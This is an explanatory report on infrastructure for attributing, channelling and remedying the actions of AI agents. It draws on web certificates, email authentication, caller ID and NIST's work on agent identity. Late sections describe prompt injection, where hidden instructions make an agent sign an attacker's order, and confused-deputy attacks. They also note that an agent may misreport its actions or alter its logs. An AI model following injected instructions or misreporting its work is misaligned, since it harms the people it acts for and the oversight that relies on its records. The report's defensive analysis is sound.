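# Agent infrastructure: shared systems for attributing AI agents, channelling their interactions and remedying the harm they do

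## What agent infrastructure is and what it is for

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as placing an order, filling in a web form or changing a file, whereas a chatbot only answers its user. Agent infrastructure is the set of technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they deal with other people and institutions. It should let others find out who is responsible for an agent, deal with the agent on known terms, and stop or repair the harm it does. The need for this infrastructure grows as agents enter ordinary commerce. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, millions of Americans already have agents buy things for them.

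Suppose a bakery with two employees takes orders through a form on its website, and customers pay on collection. On a Tuesday, an AI agent orders 300 decorated cakes for Saturday. The owner buys the ingredients, turns away two other customers and bakes through Friday night, but nobody collects the cakes. On Monday, an order for another 300 arrives in the same name. The owner has that name, a free email address and an IP address (the network address from which the order came), which belongs to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers. When she writes to the email address, she gets a fluent apology within seconds, evidently from the agent. She cannot tell who runs the agent, whom to ask to stop it, or where to send the bill.

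Up to three parties may be behind that order. The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that runs this agent and can switch it off, such as an events firm. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the firm's client, who wants cakes for a party. Someone who sends an agent on an errand from a laptop is both operator and principal. The bakery is the counterparty, meaning whoever an agent deals with, which may be a merchant, a website, a public body or another agent.

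### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed the concept in January 2025 in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They define agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are designed to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs to run. It also excludes laws, regulators' decisions and civic campaigns, though infrastructure can help put those into practice. A company might use such systems only among its own agents, or many organisations might share them across the internet, which is harder because they all have to agree on compatible versions.

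Agent infrastructure differs from system-level interventions, which change the agent itself through further training, instructions in its prompt or filtering of the data it learns from. If agents are compared to drivers, a system-level intervention is like driver training, while infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Number plates are another example of infrastructure. Together with a registry, they link a car to a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road.

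In *38.1*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Alan Chan, the paper's lead author and a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave his interviewer, Filan, two reasons why building better agents may not be enough. Developers under competitive pressure may leave safeguards out, and training may not carry over to situations that nobody foresaw. Chan thought work on the agent was probably necessary, and he did not claim that outside measures are more dependable. He wanted them as a second layer for cases where the first fails, much as road planners build roundabouts because even well-trained drivers make mistakes. The paper adds a commercial reason. Because developers still struggle to make agents resist deliberate manipulation, a company may want certification, insurance or a known responsible party before it relies on one.

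In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a short talk to AI safety researchers, Chan also argues that the parties an agent deals with have leverage over it. A chatbot affects the world through its user, but an agent running a scam has to contact the victim, obtain bank details and move money, and each step involves another party. If those parties refuse to deal with the agent, the scam fails.

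The argument is sound provided that the bakery can recognise unidentified agents and turn them away without losing too many real orders. The road analogy hides this condition, because a car cannot pass for a pedestrian, whereas an agent that fills in a web form can look much like a customer. Chan calls enforcement an open question, but suggests that websites could adapt anti-bot software from companies such as Cloudflare to block any agent without a valid ID. The 2025 paper reports no trials. Its case rests on a list of things that others might build and on analogies with roads and with the internet, where secure connections made online shopping possible on a large scale.

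### The catalogue

Chan and colleagues group nine kinds of agent infrastructure under three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. Interaction shapes how agents deal with counterparties. Response detects harmful actions and remedies them.

| Function | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Authenticates a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and links it to an agent or its actions. |
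| Attribution | Certification | Lets someone make, check and withdraw claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Give an agent instance a unique identifier that can carry further information, such as its certificates. |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from the other traffic that reaches a digital service. |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let a person or a trusted system step in. |
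| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Supplies the rules and technical means by which agents exchange messages. |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce commitments between agents, for instance by holding money in escrow. |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects and filters reports of events that could result in harm, so that someone can respond to them. |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo actions that an agent has taken. |

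The "agent instance" in the table is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools, memory and history. A million people may use the same product, but the bakery's complaint is about one copy. Chan and colleagues compare instances to an operating system's numbered processes, which an administrator can monitor or restrict one at a time.

In the bakery's case, identity binding would link the order to the events firm. A trusted intermediary could keep the firm's name private and release it if the bakery shows good cause. An agent channel could apply separate rules to orders from agents, such as requiring a deposit on any order above fifty cakes. An incident report could reach someone able to stop the agent before it orders again, and a rollback could cancel Monday's order before the flour leaves the wholesaler. A rollback would come too late for the first 300 cakes. Chan and colleagues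 accept that some actions cannot be undone and point to prevention or compensation instead.

The kinds also depend on one another. Incident reporting is more useful when agents have IDs, because an investigator can do little with a report about an anonymous agent. A service can more easily require an ID on a channel that only agents use than on a page that people and ordinary software also visit. Some of the nine kinds can benefit a firm even if no one else adopts them, such as the ability to undo its own agents' mistakes, but an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it.

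This report does not discuss oversight layers, inter-agent communication or commitment devices further. An oversight layer mainly serves the side that runs the agent, and communication protocols and commitment devices mainly concern agents dealing with other agents, whereas the bakery's problem is between an agent and a stranger. Researchers have begun to study that situation separately. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) aims to formalise "agent attribution" and claims to be the first to identify the problem, although Chan and colleagues had described the need for attribution more than a year earlier.

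### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Most of these proposals build on tools that computer security has used for decades.

A key pair is two large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the private key to produce a third number, the digital signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If somebody changes an order for 30 cakes to 300 on the way, the check fails. Working out the private key from the public one would take far more computing power than anyone has, so an outsider cannot forge a signature unless the private key leaks. However, the check doesn't identify the holder. The bakery could verify that the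 same key signed both orders without knowing that it belongs to an events firm.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a party that others already trust, that a given public key belongs to a given name. A website's certificate links a key to a web domain, and the browser checks the certificate before treating the connection as secure. Certificates can also carry other claims, such as how much autonomy an agent's user has allowed it. How reliable a certificate is depends on how carefully its issuer checks the claims. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. In research from 2009, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

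An access token is a string of characters that a service issues to software, which presents it with each request in place of the user's password. A token usually permits only certain actions and expires after a set time. Many websites use OAuth, a standard for issuing such tokens, to give outside applications access to part of a user's account. Tokens help a service see whose agent did what, but only within that service. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity on one website to its activity on another, or link a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task) to the agent that started it.

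Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what they may do. People confuse the two because logging in to a website seems to do both at once. The difference matters a good deal with agents, because the bakery might be certain it is dealing with the events firm and still not know whether the client authorised 300 cakes.

Delegation passes limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another, in a form that others can check. The client might sign a statement allowing the firm's agent to spend up to £200 on cakes before Saturday. The bakery's software would verify the signature and reject any order above the limit. If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive the same authority or less, and the bakery should be able to trace that authority back to the client. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing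 AI Agent Infrastructure?* gives the secure delegation of payment permissions as an example of what users of agents still need.

Revocation withdraws a certificate, token or permission before it expires. This is difficult because someone must tell every party that relies on the permission, or each party must check its status before acting. If the client revokes the agent's authority at noon and the bakery last checked at nine, the order still goes through. It is also hard to decide when to revoke. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour could go out of date the longer the agent operates, and they leave the conditions for revocation as a research question.

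### Liability and the state of the tools

Even if all of this had been in place and the bakery had learned on Saturday afternoon that the events firm ran the agent, it would still not have known who owed it money. The client may have asked for 30 cakes, the firm may have skipped a confirmation step, and the developer's model may have misread the number. Chan and colleagues call infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms" and state that tools for identity binding do not by themselves resolve how to allocate liability. A rollback mechanism likewise makes it possible to reverse a decision but does not settle when to do so.

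They still think identity binding is worth having, even when the person it identifies bears only part of the responsibility. When an employee's agent causes harm, for instance, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company may share the blame. This seems right, since a court can divide a loss only among parties it can identify. For a small business, though, knowing whom to sue may be of little use if the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

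The three functions have also developed at different speeds. By mid-2026 attribution was the furthest along, with developers and cloud companies converging on identity credentials made specifically for agents. Compliance remained uneven, and some popular agents ignored even robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should not access. Organisations that want their agents to interact have started to rely on shared protocols: Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, Agent2Agent for messages between agents, and Agent Payments Protocol for purchases.

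Detection and remedy are less mature. Most monitoring happens inside individual companies' systems, which a counterparty like the bakery can't access, and common standards for recording what agents do are only beginning to emerge. A business may therefore be able to learn whose agent placed an order well before it has a dependable way to have the agent stopped or recover the loss.

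## Web certificates, email authentication and caller ID as precedents

Websites, email and telephone calls all posed the bakery's problem long before agents did. Anyone could build a page that looked like a bank's, type any address into the "From" line of an email, or make any number appear on the recipient's phone. In each case engineers added signatures to a system already in use around the world. The results have varied a good deal, depending largely on whether anyone was able and willing to reject unsigned traffic.

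### Web certificates

When a browser opens a secure page (one whose address begins with "https"), the site's server sends a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The browser verifies that signature, then checks that the certificate names the domain in the address bar and carries the signature of a certificate authority. Certificate authorities are organisations that issue certificates after confirming who controls a domain. Browser and operating system makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. Almost any authority on a list can issue a certificate for any domain, so a single careless one puts every site at risk.

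Authorities issue most certificates through domain validation. When the bakery applies for one, the authority sends it a random string. The bakery's software publishes the string on its website or in the domain's DNS records (DNS is the public directory that links domain names to machines), and the authority looks it up. If the strings match, the authority issues the certificate. The process takes seconds and involves no human review. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority funded by sponsorship and donations, has issued free certificates this way since 2015. The check shows only that the applicant controlled the domain at that moment, so a fraudster who registers a misspelling of the bakery's name can get an equally valid certificate.

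Some authorities also sell certificates that they issue only after checking that a registered company runs the site. This is closer to the identity binding proposed for agents. Browsers used to show the company's name next to the address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name, though he had nothing to do with the payments company Stripe. The authority had made no mistake, since Carroll's company existed and he ran it. Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019, because research suggested that showing it there did little to protect users.

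Browser makers, above all Google, pushed websites to use certificates, which no general law requires. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every page without a secure connection "Not secure". By Google's count, the share of pages that Chrome users loaded securely rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Free certificates also spread in those years, so the warnings don't account for all of the rise. Chan and colleagues would like a similar system for agents, in which certification could warn others not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards.

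The worst known failure of the system came in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google address. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but did not tell the public. It missed the Google certificate, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had encountered the certificate, nearly all of them Iranian. Most browsers accepted it as valid. Chrome had a built-in list of the correct keys for Google's own sites, so it displayed a warning, and in late August a user in Iran asked about the warning on a Google forum. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and the company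 was bankrupt before the end of September.

Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now records nearly every certificate browsers accept. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these timestamps.

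The logs are hard to falsify. Software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint remains, which the log's operator signs. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the final fingerprint, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy could prove it. Certificate Transparency lets a domain's owner find out quickly about a false certificate, without relying on a user to notice it, but it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one.

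Public logging of certificates also gave browser makers evidence against authorities much larger than DigiNotar. In 2015 Google found in the logs that staff at Symantec, then one of the biggest issuers, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Further failures came to light, and in 2017 Google and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) decided to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates. This took until late 2018, because cutting the company off at once would have broken many websites. Symantec sold its certificate business in the meantime. In November 2024, after a series of compliance failures at Entrust, another long-established issuer, Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates but continued to accept those already in the logs until they expired. The logs' timestamps made this milder sanction possible, which hurts the issuer but mostly spares its customers.

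### Email

Email has no equivalent of the certificate authority. A domain's owner vouches for its mail by publishing records in DNS, and the recipient's mail server checks incoming messages against them. Three standards define these records and checks. Suppose the bakery sends an invoice from orders@bakery.example.

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the machine that sends the message. The bakery publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send mail for its domain, and the receiving server compares the connecting machine's address with that list. The server decides which domain's list to use from a return address in the delivery instructions, which the reader normally never sees. A fraudster can therefore put his own domain there, pass SPF, and still write the bakery's address in the visible "From" line. Forwarded messages also tend to fail SPF, because the forwarding machine isn't on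 the list.

Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the bakery's mail server uses a private key to sign the message body and selected headers, such as the sender and the subject. The receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from DNS. The signature survives simple forwarding but fails if a mailing list adds a footer. DKIM has the same gap as SPF, because the signing domain need not match the one in the "From" line.

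DMARC closes the gap by requiring a message to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The bakery also publishes a policy that asks receivers to do nothing about messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or reject them. Receivers can send the bakery reports, which may show that someone is using its name.

All of this existed by the early 2010s, but many senders didn't use it, since their mail arrived anyway, until the large mailbox providers began to require authentication. Google reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after it began to require some form of authentication from all senders. It then announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo did the same. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines bulk senders as those who send 5,000 or more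 messages a day to Gmail accounts. They must authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted messages. Webex told its business customers, who had to comply, to expect Gmail and Yahoo to reject a percentage of non-compliant mail from April 2024 and more over time. Google stepped up enforcement again in November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

The best available figures for the effect are secondhand. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats what Google told a Forbes writer: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same period, the unauthenticated mail sent to Gmail users fell from roughly 408 billion messages a year to 143 billion. Valimail, which sells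 email authentication, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly adopted authentication or DMARC policies in the first sixty days of 2024.

These numbers are impressive for a rule that no government imposed, although Google both made the rule and did the measuring. They also measure unauthenticated messages, not fraud or spam. A bulk sender can satisfy Google with a DMARC policy that requests no action on failures, and spammers can set up SPF and DKIM for their own domains as easily as the bakery can. But authentication lets Google reliably link complaints to the domain that sent the message. Google can then count how often recipients mark that domain's mail as spam, and it tells bulk senders to keep the rate below 0.3%. A spammer with a ruined reputation can still buy a new domain for a few pounds.

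### Caller ID

Unlike the other two systems, the telephone system has signing because a government ordered companies to do it. Internet telephony made it easy to "spoof" a call, that is, to display a number that isn't the caller's. The remedy in the United States is STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of industry standards under which the caller's phone company signs the number and grades how well it knows the caller. The signed record travels with the data that sets up the call. The recipient's phone company verifies the record, showing the recipient at most a tick, and uses the grade to help its software decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

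| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number. |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number. |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came in from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B. |

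To sign calls, a phone company needs a token from the system's administrator, a firm called iconectiv, and then a certificate from one of eleven approved certification authorities. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions. STI-GA (2026) counts more than 1,900 participating companies, which fund the whole system through annual fees of $450 to $97,500.

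Congress required the system in the TRACED Act of December 2019. The resulting Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules required large phone companies to sign calls by June 2021 and nearly all others to do so by the end of 2023. This requirement applies only to networks that use internet technology. Older telephone equipment cannot carry signatures, so a call that passes through it usually arrives without one.

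Coverage is therefore patchy. TNS, a company that analyses call traffic, reports that 85% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed and verified in 2025, but smaller carriers lag well behind. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software, reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share it has recorded. About a third of all calls carried an A-level attestation. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 45% for fully signed traffic. On either count, a phone company that refused all unsigned calls today would cut off many ordinary callers.

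Among signed calls, those with higher grades are less likely to be robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice). In TransNexus's data for August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. An A is therefore a fairly good sign, but nearly two in five of these graded robocalls had one, because A was by far the most common of the three grades. Out of 100,000 calls, about 33,800 were graded A, including some 540 robocalls; about 5,700 were graded B, including some 220; and about 8,000 were graded C, including some 620. Some of these robocalls will have been legal, such as reminders of medical appointments.

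Figures for illegal calls alone look worse. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (FCC, 2026) quotes an estimate from Numeracle, a company that manages businesses' caller identities, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. It also quotes the American Bankers Association, which found an A or a B on more than half of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. Both organisations were lobbying the FCC at the time, and their samples may not represent all illegal traffic. The bankers' finding is still hard to dismiss, because a call that spoofs a bank's number should never get an A.

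Many false grades occur because the signing company knows too little about the caller or its right to the number. A business may rent its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no record of the business's right to use them. Or it may buy phone service through one or more resellers, so the signing company has never dealt with it. Some companies simply take the customer's word. Lingo Telecom did so in January 2024 and gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to address New Hampshire voters. It later paid a $1 million civil penalty. Financial incentives also contribute, since phone companies earn more when they carry more calls, whoever makes them.

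It is unclear whether caller ID authentication has reduced unwanted calls. The Congressional Research Service mentions that STIR/SHAKEN has been credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but finds its effect on the total hard to pinpoint. Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports that complaints about illegal robocalls fell steadily from the 2017 fiscal year to 2024, then rose slightly in 2025. The decline began about four years before anyone had to sign calls, and the FTC attributes the lower level to its own enforcement. Automated text messages, which have no comparable signature, rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. In 2025 they were the most common way for impostors to reach their victims. Some fraudsters may have moved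 to texting because nobody authenticates it, though texting might have grown anyway.

The clearest benefit is in tracing calls afterward. Without a signature, the industry's traceback group must start with the recipient's phone company and ask each company in turn where it got the call, until it finds the source or one fails to answer. A signature identifies the company that signed the call at the start. Until recently that could still be the wrong company, because phone companies could use a third party's certificate. The FCC ended this practice with a 2024 order, and more than 550 new companies joined the system in 2025.

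Removing a bad participant has proved harder than identifying one. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 phone companies from a database in which they must register. By the end of the year, STI-GA's administrator had revoked the signing tokens of only seven companies for losing their registration. STI-GA explains that some companies had a second registration under another name or quickly registered again, and that it wanted to avoid wrongful revocations. That year, 99 companies lost their tokens over unpaid fees and another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate those fees. STI-GA's report mentions no revocations for false grades.

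The FCC has proposed to write the three grades into its own rules and to require phone companies to investigate the companies that send them calls and refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet connections. These proposals were still pending in August 2026. Mondaq's *2026 NAAG Robocall Summit* (2026) reports that industry representatives questioned that month whether the changes to the signing system would work. In September the FCC also suggested a public scorecard for phone companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026), the ratings would consider whether a company's efforts produce results for consumers, not just whether it has filed the right forms.

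### A valid signature from a dishonest sender

Even if every phone company graded its calls correctly, a good deal of fraud would get through. A man could set up a company called Oakfield Debt Relief, show the phone company his passport and company registration, and rent a number. He could then call pensioners and charge them £400 for help that never comes. His calls would deserve an A, because the phone company knows who he is and gave him the number itself. If he also had a website and sent emails, his certificate would be valid and his messages would pass DMARC, because those systems also verify identity and don't check for fraud.

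Calling a sender trustworthy means predicting how they will behave, and authentication gives only limited help with that. Victims can link their complaints to the same sender, regulators can find the person who runs a company, and a sender who has had to prove their identity may be more hesitant to commit fraud. But none of this helps the first person a fraudster calls, and it may even harm that person if they take the verification tick on their phone as a recommendation.

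TRUSTe tried to fill the gap with a certificate of good conduct, a seal that websites could display once it had certified their privacy policies. For *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman took more than 500,000 popular websites from an internet provider's list and compared TRUSTe's certifications with the safety ratings of SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the version published in 2009, again finds certified sites more than twice as likely as others to be untrustworthy.

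Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people its maker least wants. Suppose a seal costs £500 a year and the issuer barely checks anyone. A famous retailer doesn't apply, because its customers already trust it and the seal would bring in perhaps £200 in extra sales. An honest but unknown shop would gain £800, so it applies. So does a site that plants unwanted software on visitors' computers, which would gain £3,000 because it has the greatest need to look respectable. Bad sites are therefore overrepresented among those with the seal. A serious inspection would change this by making the seal more expensive for the bad site in particular. If disguising or cleaning up its practices costs more than £2,500, the bad site doesn't apply, while the honest shop pays about the same as before.

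TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It called its process rigorous and said that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also pointed out that two of the sites Edelman had criticised by name no longer held its seal, which Edelman (2006) conceded. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. TRUSTe assessed whether a site handled personal information according to its standards, but a site can state openly that it collects everything and still do harm, and visitors who saw the seal could hardly have known about this limitation. TRUSTe's claim to rigour was weakened in 2014, when it settled FTC charges that it had skipped its promised annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

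TRUSTe took its fees from the sites it judged, as phone companies earn money from the callers they grade and most certificate authorities earn it from the websites they certify. Web certificates differ because the browser makers, who earn nothing from selling certificates to the public, can put a certificate authority out of business and have done so. Nobody had comparable power over TRUSTe, and in telephony STI-GA and the FCC have used theirs sparingly.

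### How far the comparison with agents goes

All three systems identify a domain or a phone company, not the individual who wrote the message. The domain's owner or the phone company can then look up the rest in its own records. A signature on an agent's messages could work the same way, leading the bakery to the events firm or even just to the platform on which the firm runs its agent. Complaints from many small businesses could then be linked to the same firm or platform.

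Agents can be much shorter-lived than websites and phone companies. Website certificates issued since March 2026 can be valid for up to 200 days, and a domain may build up a reputation over years, but an agent instance may exist for only a few minutes. Reputation has to attach to the operator or developer, because the instance may be gone before anyone complains. A credential that expires within an hour, however, hardly needs to be revoked. Website certificates are also becoming shorter-lived, with the maximum due to fall to 47 days in 2029.

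Agents can also copy themselves. A large website may keep the same private key on hundreds of servers without much trouble, because they all do the same thing for the same owner. But a thousand copies of an agent may have a thousand different users and histories. If they shared a key, no one could tell from a signature which copy had taken an action, and revoking the key because of one copy's fault would stop them all. Each copy would need its own credential, linked to the party that issued it.

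All three systems are also designed for messages with one party behind them, but the cake order had three. The nearest precedent is the reseller problem in telephony, where phone companies began to vouch for customers they had never met, even when only two or three companies stood between the caller and the network. An agent that hires sub-agents could easily create longer chains of intermediaries.

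The most serious difference is that an attacker can hijack an agent without stealing its credentials. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent then signs the attacker's request with its own valid credentials. A criminal who breaks into the bakery's mailbox can also send messages that pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but he has to steal a password first, and the bakery can change it.

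Suppose a hidden instruction changes the client's order from 30 cakes to 300. The bakery would receive a valid signature from the right firm's agent, and checking the firm's identity would not reveal the problem. With a spending limit signed by the client, the bakery would have caught it.

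## Company identity systems that treat agents as accounts to be governed

The events firm behind the cake order has far more control over its own agents than the bakery does. It decides which accounts exist in its systems, what each one may do and when to close it. Companies already manage their employees this way through identity and access management (IAM), the software and procedures for issuing accounts, checking logins and granting permissions. Ordinary software, such as the program that runs payroll overnight, has accounts too. An account or credential that belongs to software is called a non-human identity, and a company can give one to each of its agents.

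A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can list in advance the files it needs. An agent works out its own steps. It may need the customer database for one task and the calendar for the next, and it can start other agents to help. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

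### The NIST project

That paper, published in February 2026, opened a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre builds example systems in its laboratory from products already on the market and publishes instructions for copying them, which companies don't have to follow. The paper invited comments until 2 April on how a company should identify its agents, grant them authority, log their actions and limit the damage from prompt injection. It proposed applying existing identity standards where possible.

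Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, counted about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt the existing standards or replace them, though more favoured adapting them. Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature by the time the centre begins this kind of work.

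On 27 August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described five bad practices that were already common. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers give agents keys that stay valid for months or years. Companies grant agents far more access than they need, run them under an employee's own account, and rely too heavily on a person to approve each step. Most of these are old mistakes, and the post attributes them to pressure to show results from AI quickly.

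Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with three colleagues and published on 27 October, followed with ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them into these requirements:

- Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- That identity leads back to whoever launched the agent.
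- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A record that the agent cannot alter, and that would reveal tampering, contains its actions.

NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, likewise says that companies have not implemented control over agents as detailed as people expect. NIST plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide, and the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still has a call for comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Experts find the tenets sensible, but nobody has yet measured whether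 companies that follow them have fewer incidents.

### The life of an agent's identity

Suppose Maria, a planner at the events firm, has an assistant agent that handles her email and calendar. The firm also runs a records agent, which updates the customer database.

The firm first registers both agents in its directory of accounts. Each entry lists the agent's identifier, its purpose, the tools it may use and the employee responsible for it. Companies are moving towards named human owners, according to *Identity security for AI agents* (Anthony, 2026), which reports from a conference held by SailPoint, a seller of identity software. An owner matters most after a project ends, because somebody has to remember that the agent is still running.

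When the records agent starts, it must prove that it is the program in the directory. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard for identifying running programs, lets it do this without a password stored in a configuration file, which anyone who can read the file could use to pose as the agent. A helper program on the same machine checks with the operating system which program is requesting an identity and which account started it. If these details match the firm's registration, a central server issues a certificate for a name such as "eventsfirm/records-agent". SPIRE, the best-known software for this, issues certificates that last an hour by default and renews them automatically.

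Engineers designed SPIFFE for programs whose copies are interchangeable, so all copies of a program usually share one name. Since copies of an agent are not interchangeable, the firm needs to add an identifier for each one.

The certificate identifies the agent but gives it no access. To get access, the agent presents the certificate to the firm's token server and receives an access token, which might permit changes to orders and expire after five minutes. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. An extension of OAuth called DPoP ties the token to a private key that the agent uses to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

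So far the token names only the agent. If the agent is working for Maria, the database should receive a token that names both of them. Under OAuth's 2020 token exchange standard, the agent sends the token server one token that represents Maria and another that represents itself. The server returns a new token that names Maria as the user and the agent as the current actor. The standard also permits a token that names only Maria, an option called impersonation. A company that wants to distinguish its employees' actions from those of their agents must disallow impersonation.

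Before the database makes a change, it sends the request to a separate policy program, which applies fixed rules. The firm might permit only what both Maria and the records agent are allowed to do, and require her confirmation for any order above 100 items. The policy program's decision stays the same however persuasive an email the agent has read. This helps against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without access tricks a program that has it into acting for them. Biometric Update reports that stopping such an attack requires combining delegation, minimal access, policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. But the rules can stop only what the firm has thought to forbid, so a hidden instruction will succeed if it asks for a change that Maria and the agent may both make.

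The database should then write the log entry itself, because the agent may misreport what it did or even interfere with the record. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's report of its own actions as a claim and to rely on logs from the systems it acted on.

The firm revokes the agent's authority by disabling its entry in the directory. The token server then stops issuing tokens, and the last one expires within five minutes. This works only if somebody remembers to disable the entry. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group, worries about identities that outlive their agents and unused credentials that an attacker can pick up. Kantara also warns of "identity drift",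 in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions stay the same. If the firm gives the records agent a tool for sending payments, someone should review its access that day, even though its name and owner haven't changed.

### What the log shows

Suppose the client's order stood at 30 cakes on Monday. On Tuesday morning Maria asks her assistant to update the client's record from his latest email. The assistant calls the records agent, which changes 30 to 300, and the firm's purchasing agent orders 300 cakes from the bakery. When the bill arrives, the firm opens the database log. The information it finds there depends on how the agents logged in.

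| | With a shared password | With delegated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:42 | Tuesday, 10:42 |
| User | events-admin | Maria |
| Current actor | No entry | Records agent, copy 18 |
| Called by | No entry | Maria's assistant agent, copy 3 |
| Permission | Full access | Change this client's orders until 10:45 |
| Change | Cakes: 30 to 300 | Cakes: 30 to 300 |

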